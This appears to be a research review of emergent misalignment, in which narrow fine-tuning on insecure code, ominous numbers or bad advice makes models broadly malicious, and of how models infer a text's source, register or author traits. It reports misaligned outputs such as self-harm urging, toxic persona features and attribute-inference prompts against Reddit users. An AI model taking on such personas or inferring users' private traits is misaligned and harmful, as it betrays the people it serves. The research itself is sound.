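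Single words can't explain the link. A referee for *Nature*, which published the experiment, suspected that the training code was full of words like "exploit", "kill" and "payload". Betley and colleagues replied, in the published *Peer Review File*, that the first two never appear and that "payload" appears five times in 6,000 rows, as part of function calls. They had also removed all comments from the code. If co-occurrence explains the result, the model must recognise that the code is insecure and associate that insecurity with hostile talk. This may be why insecure code causes emergent misalignment in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families only in the variants specialised for coding, as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes. The ordinary variants were presumably trained on much the same forums, but may be worse at recognising insecure code.

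An experiment with numbers gives the co-occurrence explanation better support. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on lists of numbers with ugly associations, such as 666, and the model again became misaligned. It did not become misaligned after training on numbers that GPT-4o had produced without a system message or with a benign one. The numbers are harmless in themselves and objectionable only because of what they appear alongside in other text. However, Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, saw no such effect when he trained a Qwen coding model on the same data.

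Betley and colleagues' most famous control doesn't settle whether the model infers an author or only learns text statistics. They kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, and the misalignment disappeared from their main tests. On the persona view, the model was now acting as a teacher's helper instead of a saboteur. Text statistics could also explain the result, because insecure code that follows a mention of a class tends to appear on course pages. The referee made nearly the same objection, suggesting that the educational requests supply strong benign cues and that the model needn't perceive any deception in the original version.

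### Distance inside the model

The co-occurrence explanation can also be stated geometrically. A network usually has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. If two features have directions of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, strengthening one by $\alpha$ raises the reading on the other by $\alpha\cos\theta$. Training data whose features lie close to toxic ones could therefore make a model more toxic even if the data are harmless. In *Understanding emergent misalignment via feature superposition geometry*, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) look for the cause of emergent misalignment in this overlap.

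A similar calculation works for whole prompts. Suppose the harmfulness of a reply is $w \cdot x$, where $x$ is the model's internal activity on the prompt and $w$ is a set of adjustable weights. A training step that makes the reply to one prompt more harmful adds $\eta\, x_{\text{train}}$ to $w$, where $\eta$ is the step size. For any other prompt, harmfulness then changes by

$$\eta\; x_{\text{new}} \cdot x_{\text{train}}$$

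so harm should spread furthest to the prompts that look most like the training prompts to the model. Real networks aren't linear, but this gives a prediction that researchers can make before fine-tuning anything.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested such a prediction on twelve combinations of six models and four harmful datasets. They took 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where the public chats with models, keeping only prompts that allow an evil answer. They measured each prompt's distance from the average training prompt in the original model's internal representations, as 1 minus the cosine similarity. They then fine-tuned the model and had a judge score its replies for evil from 0 to 100. When they sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20, the correlation between a group's distance and its evil score averaged −0.73, compared with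 −0.07 before fine-tuning.

That is a strong relationship, though the correlation somewhat overstates it. It uses group averages, which hide the variation between individual prompts, and Li and colleagues report the layer with the strongest correlation, although many layers showed the pattern. With the three advice datasets (medicine, finance and extreme sports), the closest prompts were also the most open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil reply. The insecure-code results don't have this problem.

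Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. They used a system message to tell four of the original models to be evil. The models' average evil score was 50, compared with 28 after fine-tuning on insecure code, but their scores no longer depended consistently on distance. The average correlation between score and distance was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned models. It was +0.43 when the prompt contained eight examples of evil answers.

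These averages hide large differences between models. The Olmo model had a correlation of −0.66 when told to be evil and −0.65 when fine-tuned, while the prompted Gemma model's was +0.69. More importantly, the persona selection model allows the prompt to change which character answers, so a question that resembles the training data could bring out the saboteur more often than a less similar one. The study is good evidence against a saboteur who is equally likely to answer every prompt, but much weaker evidence against a speaker whom the model infers afresh from each prompt.

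There is better evidence against the idea that different kinds of harmful training bring out the same villainous character. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* found that training on different harmful datasets changes a model's weights in similar directions, as we would expect if they all brought out one character. But Li and colleagues compared directions in the models' activations and found that the similarity depends on which datasets are compared. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical-advice direction lowered the rate to 1.3%. If both kinds of training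 brought out the same character, removing either direction should have lowered the rate. Format seems to account for part of the difference, since the medical and financial data both consist of requests for advice.

Distance is also a poor predictor of how random tokens change a model's evil score. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question without changing its meaning, the average evil score varied by 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. The correlation between distance and these changes was only −0.06 to −0.12 in the three models they tested. A direction they had fitted to the models' evil scores on other prompts predicted the changes better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

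We still need to explain why a model doesn't simply learn to write bad code and leave everything else alone. Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn only the narrow behaviour, but only if training also penalises it for departing from its original predictions. General misalignment fitted the training data better, was more robust to perturbation, and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. So general misalignment seems to use something that pretraining had already made important.

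Cundy's experiment gives weaker evidence in a similar direction. He used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a frozen model, and varied the add-on's size over 18 settings. Misalignment was highest at medium sizes. Cundy suggests that a small add-on can't learn a new skill, so it has to amplify a persona the model already contains, while a large one can learn the skill itself. But the average misalignment rate was only about 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions. Even a stronger result would not show whether the add-on had amplified a persona or a cluster of associated text.

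### Lowered inhibitions

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2025, proposed that fine-tuning on insecure code breaks GPT-4o's controls and exposes the old text predictor. The post repeated the original fine-tuning and found the resulting model more chatty than evil. The model said that as ruler of the world it would make kindness mandatory and build "empathy centers". It sometimes returned nothing, and when a user introduced herself as a Muslim woman and asked about God, it replied "As a Muslim, I", as if continuing her text.

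The researchers reasoned that if the fine-tuned model's controls had broken, it should sound more human. They asked it what it thought of God, with the user presented as a devout man or woman of one of five faiths (including Jedi, as a control). They also asked what excited it most when it was behaving as if drunk. They collected 100 responses from the fine-tuned model and from ordinary GPT-4o, and had GPT-4o estimate the chance that a human had written each one. The fine-tuned model scored far higher, and the difference was significant for every religion except Jedi.

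Owain Evans, one of the insecure-code researchers, replied that the test should have included models fine-tuned on secure code and models fine-tuned on insecure code for teaching. All the fine-tuned models are less coherent than GPT-4o and may all sound more human. The writers admitted that the secure-code model loses coherence without becoming misaligned, and that they couldn't explain the results with numbers.

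Other experiments count against a simple loss of safety training as the explanation. In the *Nature* exchange, the same referee suggested that fine-tuning was undoing RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which a model learns from people's ratings. Betley and colleagues answered that a Qwen base model, which had never had RLHF, also became misaligned. When asked to fill in a web template for a bored user, it produced a page telling the user to hurt themselves. The referee thought a coding template was too close to the training data to count. But Betley and colleagues could also cite work on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which became about as misaligned as the normal one. Models that researchers had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, which had lost their refusals, also behaved very differently from the insecure-code models.

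A model without safety training has still learned to be a helpful assistant, so fine-tuning could be weakening what it learned. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) gives the best evidence that it does. OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder with about two million features to compare GPT-4o's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. It then strengthened the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most, one at a time, while the misaligned models generated text.

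Several of these features restored good behaviour. The one that had fallen furthest brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model. On web pages it responds to instructional and consumer-advice writing, and in chats it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Of the other nine among the ten most effective, two respond to answers in question-and-answer text and four to kinds of advice. OpenAI calls the strongest an "assistant persona" feature, but most of the ten could equally be described as features for registers of writing.

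Weakening these features in the original model could make it misaligned only to a limited extent. By contrast, OpenAI reports that features that had become more active during fine-tuning could push a model towards or away from misalignment. Wang and colleagues (2026) had identified those features earlier in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, and the most powerful was one for a toxic persona. So losing the assistant's habits seems to remove a protection, while the malice comes from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues also restored alignment with only a few hundred harmless training examples, which suggests that the helpful behaviour was still there. All of this is compatible with the selection view, because the speakers' shares add up to 1 and a toxic character can gain only if others lose.

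### Personas that blur together

Fine-tuning might instead damage a model's ability to keep characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) tested this on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models. It compared each model with one version trained on insecure code and another trained on secure code. Every version played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answered 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. Each character answered each question ten times, for a total of 30,000 answers per version.

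After insecure-code training, the characters became cruder. GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating in 19% of its answers before the training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The answers also became less stable. When GPT-4o answered the same question repeatedly in the same role, its highest and lowest ratings differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure code, 2 after secure code and none before the training.

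Costa and Vicente checked that the models hadn't lost general ability. None showed a detectable loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o still made no errors in 300 attempts to look up numbers in a table. But training on harmless code also caused much of the instability. Their measure of consistency within a role fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after secure code. On open questions, one Qwen model's coherence score dropped from 99 to 51 after insecure code and to 46 after secure code. So in some of these comparisons, only a fairly small part of the damage is specific to harmful data.

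They also looked inside that Qwen model while it read 1,000 descriptions of characters. For each layer they calculated how many directions the differences between characters occupy, using the participation ratio

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along direction $i$. Variation spread equally over ten directions gives 10, and variation along one direction gives 1. Moving every character the same distance towards evil would leave the number unchanged. In the last layer it was 10.5% lower after insecure code than in the original, about 7 points more than the change after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two kinds of training was only half a point, and there was one training run of each kind.

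Another result fits badly with the view that training selects a villain. The original models gave care and fairness low ratings when asked to play toxic characters. Most of the insecure-code models, answering as themselves, rated nearly everything highly, including care and fairness. This looks more like confusion than malice. Costa and Vicente don't think it replaces the selection view. They propose separating selection from collapse by training on harmful data while penalising any change in how the model plays other characters. If the Assistant still turns malicious, selection can happen without collapse.

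### Reading motives into models

All of these studies depend on someone judging that an answer is misaligned and then attributing it to a persona or some other cause. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, think that researchers often infer human motives from odd behaviour too quickly. They distinguish evidence that a behaviour occurs, evidence that it has harmful effects, and evidence about its cause. A claim about an inner character is a claim about cause, so it needs interventions and tests of rival explanations.

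They show how unreliable the basic measurements can be. Rescoring the same answers with different judges, and with different treatment of scores exactly on the threshold, moved the misalignment rate from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 statements of unpopular but harmless taste in areas such as art and music, and 5.9% of its coherent answers to the usual questions were misaligned. Another 200 harmless examples about excrement gave 4.5%. Earlier researchers had reported 4.0% after training on misaligned code, so when effects are small, it is hard to tell whether the training data was harmful or merely peculiar.

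Word association doesn't easily explain the result for unpopular taste in music, which presumably doesn't often appear next to threats. The persona view can explain it as the model adopting a contrarian persona, and the damage view can explain it as an effect of any unusual training. Gupta and colleagues say their result doesn't decide between such explanations.

The same caution applies to features. Gupta and colleagues tried two published deception probes on honest text that only looked deceptive, such as sarcasm or an actor reciting a lie. In several tests, the probes wrongly flagged 87% to 100% of the examples. A "toxic persona" feature could likewise be responding to villains' dialogue as a kind of text. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2026) examined hundreds of thousands of articles and found that the use of human terms for language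 models is growing.

Supporters of the selection view can fairly reply that the largest effects are far too big to be explained by the judge. In Costa and Vicente's tests, the same judge gave GPT-4.1 an average alignment score of 94 out of 100 after secure code and 42 after insecure code. Some of the evidence is also causal, since strengthening or weakening the toxic feature changes how models behave. And the mixture formula doesn't require motives, since "malicious" can be shorthand for outputs that tend to occur together. But none of this shows that the speaker variable represents a person, and current studies of emergent misalignment give little reason to prefer that description to a cluster of text habits.

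### Where the views meet, and what could separate them

The forum reader who proposed the co-occurrence explanation went on to say that the models are "completely aligned, but to dark web hacker trolls". That is a claim about speakers. The slide from one idea to the other is natural, because a community's statistics may be all that a speaker variable consists of. Suppose each type of speaker $s$ has habits $a$ and $b$ independently of each other. Then the two habits occur together with probability

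$$p(a,b) = \sum_s p(s)\,p(a \mid s)\,p(b \mid s)$$

A model could store how often each pair of habits occurs together, or it could store how often each type of speaker shows each habit, along with each type's share. With 1,000 habits and 20 types of speaker, the first method takes 499,500 numbers and the second about 20,000. A network with limited capacity might well learn the shorter list. We could then correctly describe those numbers as either compressed co-occurrence or knowledge of authors.

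The two views make different predictions about behaviour that never appears beside the training cue. If no page contains both insecure code and reckless medical advice, pair counts alone give no reason to expect a link between them. A model that has grouped writers can still link them, provided other pages show that the same sort of person does both. Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment came close to this case, but their network's training data already included other truthful agents using every operator.

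A stricter test would need a pretraining set built for the purpose. In it, a group of named writers would use an invented spelling on pages about gardening and give reckless advice about medicines on other pages, in ordinary spelling. No page would include both. A researcher would fine-tune the model on unsigned gardening pages in the invented spelling, then ask it about medicines. As a control, the researcher would repeat the test with the names on the medical pages shuffled before pretraining, which changes only who wrote what. General damage from fine-tuning should be the same in both cases, and so should any effect that depends on spelling and medicine within a page. If recklessness rises only without the shuffling, the model has linked a writer's traits across pages. That would support most of what the speaker view claims, although an opponent could still describe the link as a chain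 of associations running through a name.

Ordinary web text doesn't allow such control, so most available evidence concerns less decisive differences. The table lists what each view most naturally predicts.

| Point at issue | The model infers an author | The model tracks what occurs together | Fine-tuning weakens the Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model identify a text's source? | Yes, and it groups sources by the kind of person writing | Yes, from words, topic and format | No clear prediction before fine-tuning; harmful training may blur the differences |
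| What do source labels do in pretraining? | They bring in the writer's conduct, even on topics the source never covers | They bring in whatever usually follows the label | Little |
| Is character separable from style? | Yes; changing one can leave the other alone | Only where the training text already separates them | The Assistant's habits can fade without another character replacing them |
| What if the voice changes and the content doesn't? | Conduct changes if the voice suggests a different sort of person | Conduct shifts towards what usually accompanies that voice | Any unfamiliar voice does similar damage, friendly or hostile |
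| What does fine-tuning on raw human text do? | Little, if the model treats the pages as other people's writing | Behaviour shifts towards the pages, most of all on similar prompts | The model drifts back towards a base model, whatever the pages contain |

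## How well text gives away its source, and whether training preserves it

A language model can infer who is writing only if the text contains clues. Researchers have tested how well programs can identify a text's dataset, its register or its author's traits from the text alone. They have had the most success with datasets, although some of the clues that identify a dataset have nothing to do with who wrote the text.

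### Telling datasets apart

In dataset classification, a program reads a passage and guesses which dataset it came from. The method began in computer vision in 2011, when Torralba and Efros found that a classifier could often tell which collection a photograph belonged to. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, applied it to the text that developers use for pretraining. They worked as follows:

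1. They took 160 million tokens from each dataset. The label of each passage was the name of its dataset, so nobody had to annotate anything.
2. They pretrained a small network of 160 million parameters to predict web text, then replaced its last layer, which scores possible next tokens, with one that scores the datasets.
3. They trained this network on the labelled text. It guessed the dataset after every token, so it learned to classify short openings as well as long passages.
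4. They tested it on 8,192 new passages from each dataset and counted the correct answers.

A classifier of this kind estimates $p(s \mid \text{text})$, the weight in the mixture formula, with a dataset in place of the speaker.

Some sources are easy to tell apart. The RedPajama-1T dataset combines arXiv papers, GitHub code, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia and two sets of general web pages. A classifier identified the right source 98.25% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. This is unsurprising, since a person can also tell code from an encyclopedia.

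The harder test used datasets that all come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and were cleaned in similar ways. On three of these, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, the classifier was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With two more similar datasets added, it was right 60.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

People find this much harder. Two machine learning researchers studied examples from C4 and FineWeb, then sorted 50 unlabelled passages from each. They averaged 63% accuracy, while the classifier scored about 88% on the same two datasets. The sample is very small, and the researchers had seen far fewer examples than the classifier. Still, a careful reader evidently doesn't notice the clues quickly.

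Accuracy on the three crawls changed by only about half a percentage point between classifiers of 25 million and 410 million parameters, but it rose with passage length. A much stronger text encoder, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, reached 82%, compared with 73% for the small network trained on the same data, so the usual figures understate how much information the text holds about its source.

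### What gives a dataset away

DCLM-Baseline is the most distinctive of the seven web datasets that Mansour and Heckel examined. Their classifier separated it from each of the others with 97% to 99% accuracy, partly because its makers extracted the text from web pages with a tool that very often puts a blank line between sentences. A model trained on the dataset will learn this spacing, even though the writers of the pages didn't add it.

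No single feature separates C4 from FineWeb so obviously. To find out what does, Mansour and Heckel had GPT-4o-mini rewrite both datasets in three ways and trained a new classifier on each version. They also tried removing the formatting from the original text, and reducing each passage to counts of each word it contains.

| Version of the text | Accuracy, C4 against FineWeb |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
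| Rewritten sentence by sentence, keeping format and structure | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely, keeping length and content | 79.5% |
| Rewritten without line breaks, lists or other formatting, unless needed | 66.0% |
| Original wording, with line breaks, list markers and extra spaces removed | 72.4% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

The first two rewrites put the text into GPT-4o-mini's words, which presumably removed much of each writer's individual voice. Accuracy fell by only 4 and 8 points, so the writers' voices can't account for most of the difference between these two datasets. Formatting matters more, since stripping it from the original text lowered accuracy by 15 points and the rewrite that discouraged it lowered accuracy by 21. Part of the remaining signal is probably subject matter, because word counts alone gave accuracy 13 points above guessing.

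The age of the pages seems to matter less than one might expect. C4 comes from a crawl made in April 2019, while the pages in DolmaCC, another of the seven datasets, date from 2020 to 2023. A classifier could have used mentions of recent events to tell the two apart, but this pair was the hardest to separate, at 69.4%.

Dataset makers also choose which kinds of writing to keep, and this part of the fingerprint does reflect people. The filter behind DCLM-Baseline, for example, favours text that resembles either exchanges with an AI assistant or popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Wettig and colleagues applied this filter and the one behind FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational pages, to the same crawl. Comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% of the crawl, 12.4% after the DCLM filter and 4.4% after the educational filter. Encyclopedia-style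 articles rose from 3.6% to 6.9% with the DCLM filter and to 15.2% with the educational one. Being able to tell a forum from an encyclopedia therefore helps a classifier tell the two filtered datasets apart.

Mansour and Heckel point out that this kind of difference limits what the method can show. Suppose two datasets draw on the same two sources, but 70% of the first dataset comes from source A and 70% of the second comes from source B. Even a classifier that recognises both sources perfectly can do no better than assign every A page to the first dataset and every B page to the second, and it will be wrong 30% of the time. In general, if a passage $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in one dataset and $q(x)$ in the other, and the test uses both equally, the best possible accuracy is

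$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

In the example the sum is 0.4 + 0.4, which gives an accuracy of 70%. No page in that example carries any trace of its dataset, so the classifier beats chance only because the proportions differ. On real datasets, accuracy can reflect both such traces and differences in proportions, and a single percentage doesn't separate them.

### What a trained model keeps

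If a dataset's fingerprint survives training, it should be possible to identify the dataset from text the model writes. Mansour and Heckel tested this on three base models, each pretrained on a single dataset: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM-Baseline, and a smaller model on FineWeb-Edu. They had each model write 8,192 passages, each starting from a single token sampled according to how often it begins passages in that model's training data.

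They then ran a classifier trained only on the original datasets. It assigned 89.15% of the generated passages to the right dataset, compared with 89.76% of the real ones. The models had evidently learned almost all the distinguishing patterns in their data, including those that came from software. But each model had seen only one dataset, so it didn't need to identify which dataset a passage came from.

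A model trained on several sources has to keep them apart to some extent. Mansour and Heckel also used two 1.3-billion-parameter models whose developers had published the exact training mixture. One was trained on books, GitHub, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, and the other on those four plus arXiv, Stack Exchange and C4. Each model generated 2,048 passages from a random first token, and a classifier sorted them by source. For most sources, a source's share of the passages was close to its share of the training data. The classifier confused some Common Crawl text with C4, which is derived from Common Crawl. It assigned almost none of the first model's passages to arXiv or Stack Exchange, which were not in that model's training data.

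The mixture formula predicts roughly this for a model given almost no context, since each source should then appear about as often as its share $p(s)$. Andreas found the same pattern with the three types of author in his toy encyclopedia. But the classifier assigns one source to every passage, even one that blends two, so matching shares don't prove that each passage keeps to one source throughout.

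Mansour and Heckel's prediction experiment gives better evidence that a model uses such differences. They pretrained one small model on each of the seven web datasets and an eighth on an equal mixture of all seven, keeping the total amount of text the same for every model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Training data | Perplexity on C4 | Perplexity on DCLM-Baseline |
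|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 30.5 | 54.8 |
| DCLM-Baseline only | 41.2 | 32.3 |
| Equal mixture of all seven | 32.8 | 33.4 |

The mixed model came close to both specialists, though it had seen only about a seventh as much of each dataset as that dataset's specialist had. It could hardly have done so if it had always predicted a blank line after a sentence, or never had, so its predictions must have depended on the sort of text it was given. But it could predict blank lines just from those already in the passage, without representing a writer.

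Fine-tuning can transfer a fingerprint too. Mansour and Heckel collected several chat models' answers to the same prompts from OpenHermes, a public fine-tuning dataset. Their small classifier could tell almost every pair of models apart, but did no better than chance on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. A stronger classifier still misclassified 30% of those two models' answers. The two were much easier to tell apart on prompts from other collections, so Mansour and Heckel suggest that DeepSeek's fine-tuning data may have included GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes prompts.

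To test whether such training could have this effect, they fine-tuned a Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 of the prompts. On new prompts, the stronger classifier's accuracy at telling Qwen from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. This makes their explanation for DeepSeek plausible but doesn't prove it. It also shows that a fairly small set of answers can move a model's writing style a good part of the way towards another model's.

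### Recognising registers, topics and formats

People assign register labels by judging what a page is for, so the labels a classifier learns from are not perfectly reliable. The classifier from Henriksson and colleagues has an average F1 score of 77%, which drops to 66% on eleven languages for which it had no labelled examples. Scores on those languages range from 51% in Japanese to 82% in Urdu. The languages were new only to the labelling task, because the underlying network had already been trained on web text in 100 languages. Some of the test sets are small, with 100 pages for Japanese and 160 for Urdu.

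Some registers are easier than others to recognise in a new language. In an earlier study, Repo and colleagues trained a classifier only on English pages and tested it on Finnish, French and Swedish. Its overall F1 score was 61% to 69%, compared with 73% to 83% for classifiers trained on the language being tested. But it recognised discussion pages about as well as those classifiers did. In French, it found 87% of them, against 89% for the classifier trained on French. Discussion pages evidently have something in common across these languages. The English-trained classifier did much worse on pages that use information to persuade or sell. It correctly labelled only 12% to 23% of them, compared with 67% to 82% for the classifiers trained on the language being tested. Repo and colleagues suggest this is partly because such pages were rare in the English training set.

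Better networks haven't raised the scores much. Henriksson and colleagues tried several of different sizes and designs, and none averaged above 77% when trained and tested on the full data. They suspected that many pages have no clear register. For example, a page urging readers to give up meat on Mondays is clearly persuasive, but it fits none of the persuasive subregisters because it is neither an editorial nor a sales pitch.

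A tool that flags doubtful labels picked out 24% of the pages. A classifier trained and tested on the remaining pages scored 91%, but it scored only 39% on the flagged ones. The tool flags a page when a classifier's prediction strongly disagrees with the human label, so removing those pages was bound to raise the score. The 91% is therefore a generous estimate of how well a program can identify clear cases. The flagged pages were also useful for training, since the classifier that never saw them scored only 59% on the full set.

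Wettig and colleagues report higher figures for WebOrganizer, their system for labelling topic and format separately, but these measure agreement between models. They had a large Llama model label web pages, then trained two small classifiers to imitate it. The classifiers matched the large model on 93.5% of pages for topic and 91.8% for format, counting only pages where the large model was at least 75% confident. This threshold excludes 14% of the topic labels and 21% of the format labels. No human judgement enters into these figures, so they don't show whether the labels are right.

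The small classifiers also took each page's web address as input. Without it, agreement fell by 1.4 points for topic and 2.9 points for format. The address therefore adds some information about what kind of document a page is, but the classifier got most of what it needed from the text.

### From the site to the person

Programs can also guess personal facts about the writer. Researchers have trained classifiers to predict age and gender from text since at least 2013. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that general-purpose language models could infer such facts too. Their study used 520 real Reddit profiles labelled with eight attributes. *SPARC* (2026) notes that the models didn't depend on having memorised the posts.

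*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reproduces a version of the prompt. It tells the model that it is an expert investigator playing a guessing game, presents one author's comments, and asks for step-by-step reasoning and three guesses. It also tells the model to consider both the information in the comments and the language used. A good guess could therefore come from a remark about a school run as easily as from tone, and only a guess based on tone would show that the model can tell who is speaking from how they write. Success also doesn't require an elaborate idea of people, since *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that fairly simple classifiers can infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments.

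More recent work looks for such information inside a model. Some models keep a running memory of what they have read, called a recurrent state. In November 2026, *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* reported predicting authors' ages from less than 0.2% of the numbers in a Qwen model's state. For authors the predictor had not trained on, the predictions were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. Sex, relationship status and education level were also somewhat predictable.

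The 300 authors in this test are invented profiles from SynthPAI, a dataset in which language models wrote Reddit-style comments based on each profile. A model told to write as a 60-year-old may rely on stereotypes that don't fit real 60-year-olds, which would make age easier to detect, though SynthPAI's makers did check their conclusions against real data.

A more basic problem is that a classifier can find a signal the language model never uses. The recurrent state is computed from the words, so it may keep enough of them for the classifier to learn which words go with which ages, even if the language model never groups them by the writer's age. Researchers could steer that signal to test whether the model uses it.

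Even when a model states a guess about the writer, it may be relying on register. In most natural text, older people write more formally, so a model can guess age fairly well from formality alone. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) separates age from formality with three texts whose writers' recorded ages contradict the stereotype. The study describes six leading models attributing texts to the wrong age, with poorly calibrated confidence. Three texts can't establish how often this happens, but they test for reliance on the stereotype, which the usual benchmarks reward.

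### Giving a model one person's writing

Cho and Cheong (2026), in *Personality Latents*, asked whether a list of numbers learned from someone's posts could make a model answer new questions in a way that reflects that person's personality. They kept the weights of the model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fixed.

Each person gets a vector $z$ of 128 numbers. A small network called an adapter turns $z$ into 24 vectors that go before the prompt and act like an instruction. Cho and Cheong trained the adapter and each person's $z$ together so that the frozen model gave that person's real posts a higher probability. They also required each person's $z$ to predict that person's posts better than someone else's $z$ did. Otherwise, the adapter could have ignored $z$ and learned the same instruction for everyone.

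For a new person, a second network makes a first guess at $z$ from their posts. Sixty small steps then improve it by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] + \lambda \|z\|^2$$

where $x$ is one of the person's posts and $\lambda$ sets a penalty that keeps the numbers small. Nothing in this procedure mentions personality. The vector is close to the speaker $s$ in the mixture formula, except that researchers supply it instead of leaving the model to infer it.

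Cho and Cheong tested 360 people left out of training. Given a person's vector, the model answered everyday questions, such as how it would react if someone cancelled a plan it had been looking forward to. A separate scorer, trained on real people's posts, then predicted personality from the answers. The results below use the Myers-Briggs scheme, which sorts people on four either-or scales such as introvert or extravert. The score is the chance that the scorer ranks a person from one side of a scale above a person from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

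| What the model received | Everyday questions | Interview questions |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own vector | 0.754 | 0.782 |
| Five of the person's posts, in the prompt | 0.592 | 0.656 |
| Nothing | 0.528 | 0.556 |
| Another person's vector | 0.499 | 0.468 |

The last row shows that the effect depends on using the right person's vector, not just any vector. The vectors also worked, though less well, on a Llama model that wasn't used to make them. With a newly trained adapter, that model scored 0.592 with the right vector and 0.492 with somebody else's, a difference that was barely statistically significant. So the vectors capture something about a person's writing that isn't specific to one model.

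It is less clear whether that something is personality. Cho and Cheong warn that the scorer may respond to topic or vocabulary. They repeated the scoring with two text encoders that weren't built to recognise authors, and their method still came first, though its score fell to 0.686 with one of them. But the Myers-Briggs labels come from types that forum members displayed beside their names. These members may well discuss their type or gather with others who share it, so the vector could reflect a community's habits.

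The results were much weaker on the Big Five, a set of personality traits with better scientific support. No method scored above 0.61 on one set of essays, and the correlation between predicted and measured traits never rose above 0.21 on another collection. Personality also wasn't the main way the vectors differed, since none of the ten directions along which they varied most correlated statistically significantly with any Myers-Briggs scale.

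## What training on one register or community does to a model

Two models with the same design can turn out quite differently when trained on different kinds of text. Researchers have trained models on single registers, one party's tweets, 4chan posts and documents about well-behaved AI. These choices changed what the models could do, which opinions they expressed and how easily later training could correct them. It is harder to say whether the models learned anything about the writers, because changing the source usually changes the writers, their subjects and their vocabulary together.

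### One register at a time

Myntti and colleagues sorted English pages by the register labels in the HPLT crawl and trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each register, using up to 100 billion tokens per model. They covered the nine main registers, plus news reports, descriptions of a thing or person, and pages labelled both how-to and informational. They evaluated each model on nine multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, where random guessing would average about 31%.

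| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pages labelled both how-to and informational | 46.5% |
| Random sample of the whole crawl | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to or instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Informational description | 43.7% |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1% |
| Spoken | 42.2% |
| News reports | 41.8% |
| Informational persuasion | 39.3% |
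| Machine-translated | 37.4% |
| Lyrical | 35.8% |

News did surprisingly badly, given that developers often treat newspapers as a model of good text. It scored more than two points below narrative, the broader register that includes it, presumably because the blogs and other stories in that register supplied something that news reports lack. Opinion text, which includes reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, produced a surprisingly capable model, as good as the one trained on instructions. Myntti and colleagues trained only one model on each dataset, so a gap of a point or less could be due to chance.

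The models differ more on individual tests than in their average scores. The how-to model beat almost all the others on everyday physical tasks and on choosing a plausible end to a passage, but it was among the worst on academic subjects and general knowledge. The narrative model did well on questions about social situations and on working out who a pronoun refers to, but it scored barely above chance on the harder science questions. The informational model was best on science and academic subjects and mediocre or worse on most other tests.

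Wettig and colleagues found a similar split with different labels and a different method. They trained 512 very small models on varied mixtures of web pages and used the results to predict the best mixture for each of two tests. The predicted mixture for the passage-completion test had many more tutorials, while the one for the test of academic subjects favored academic writing and Q&A forums.

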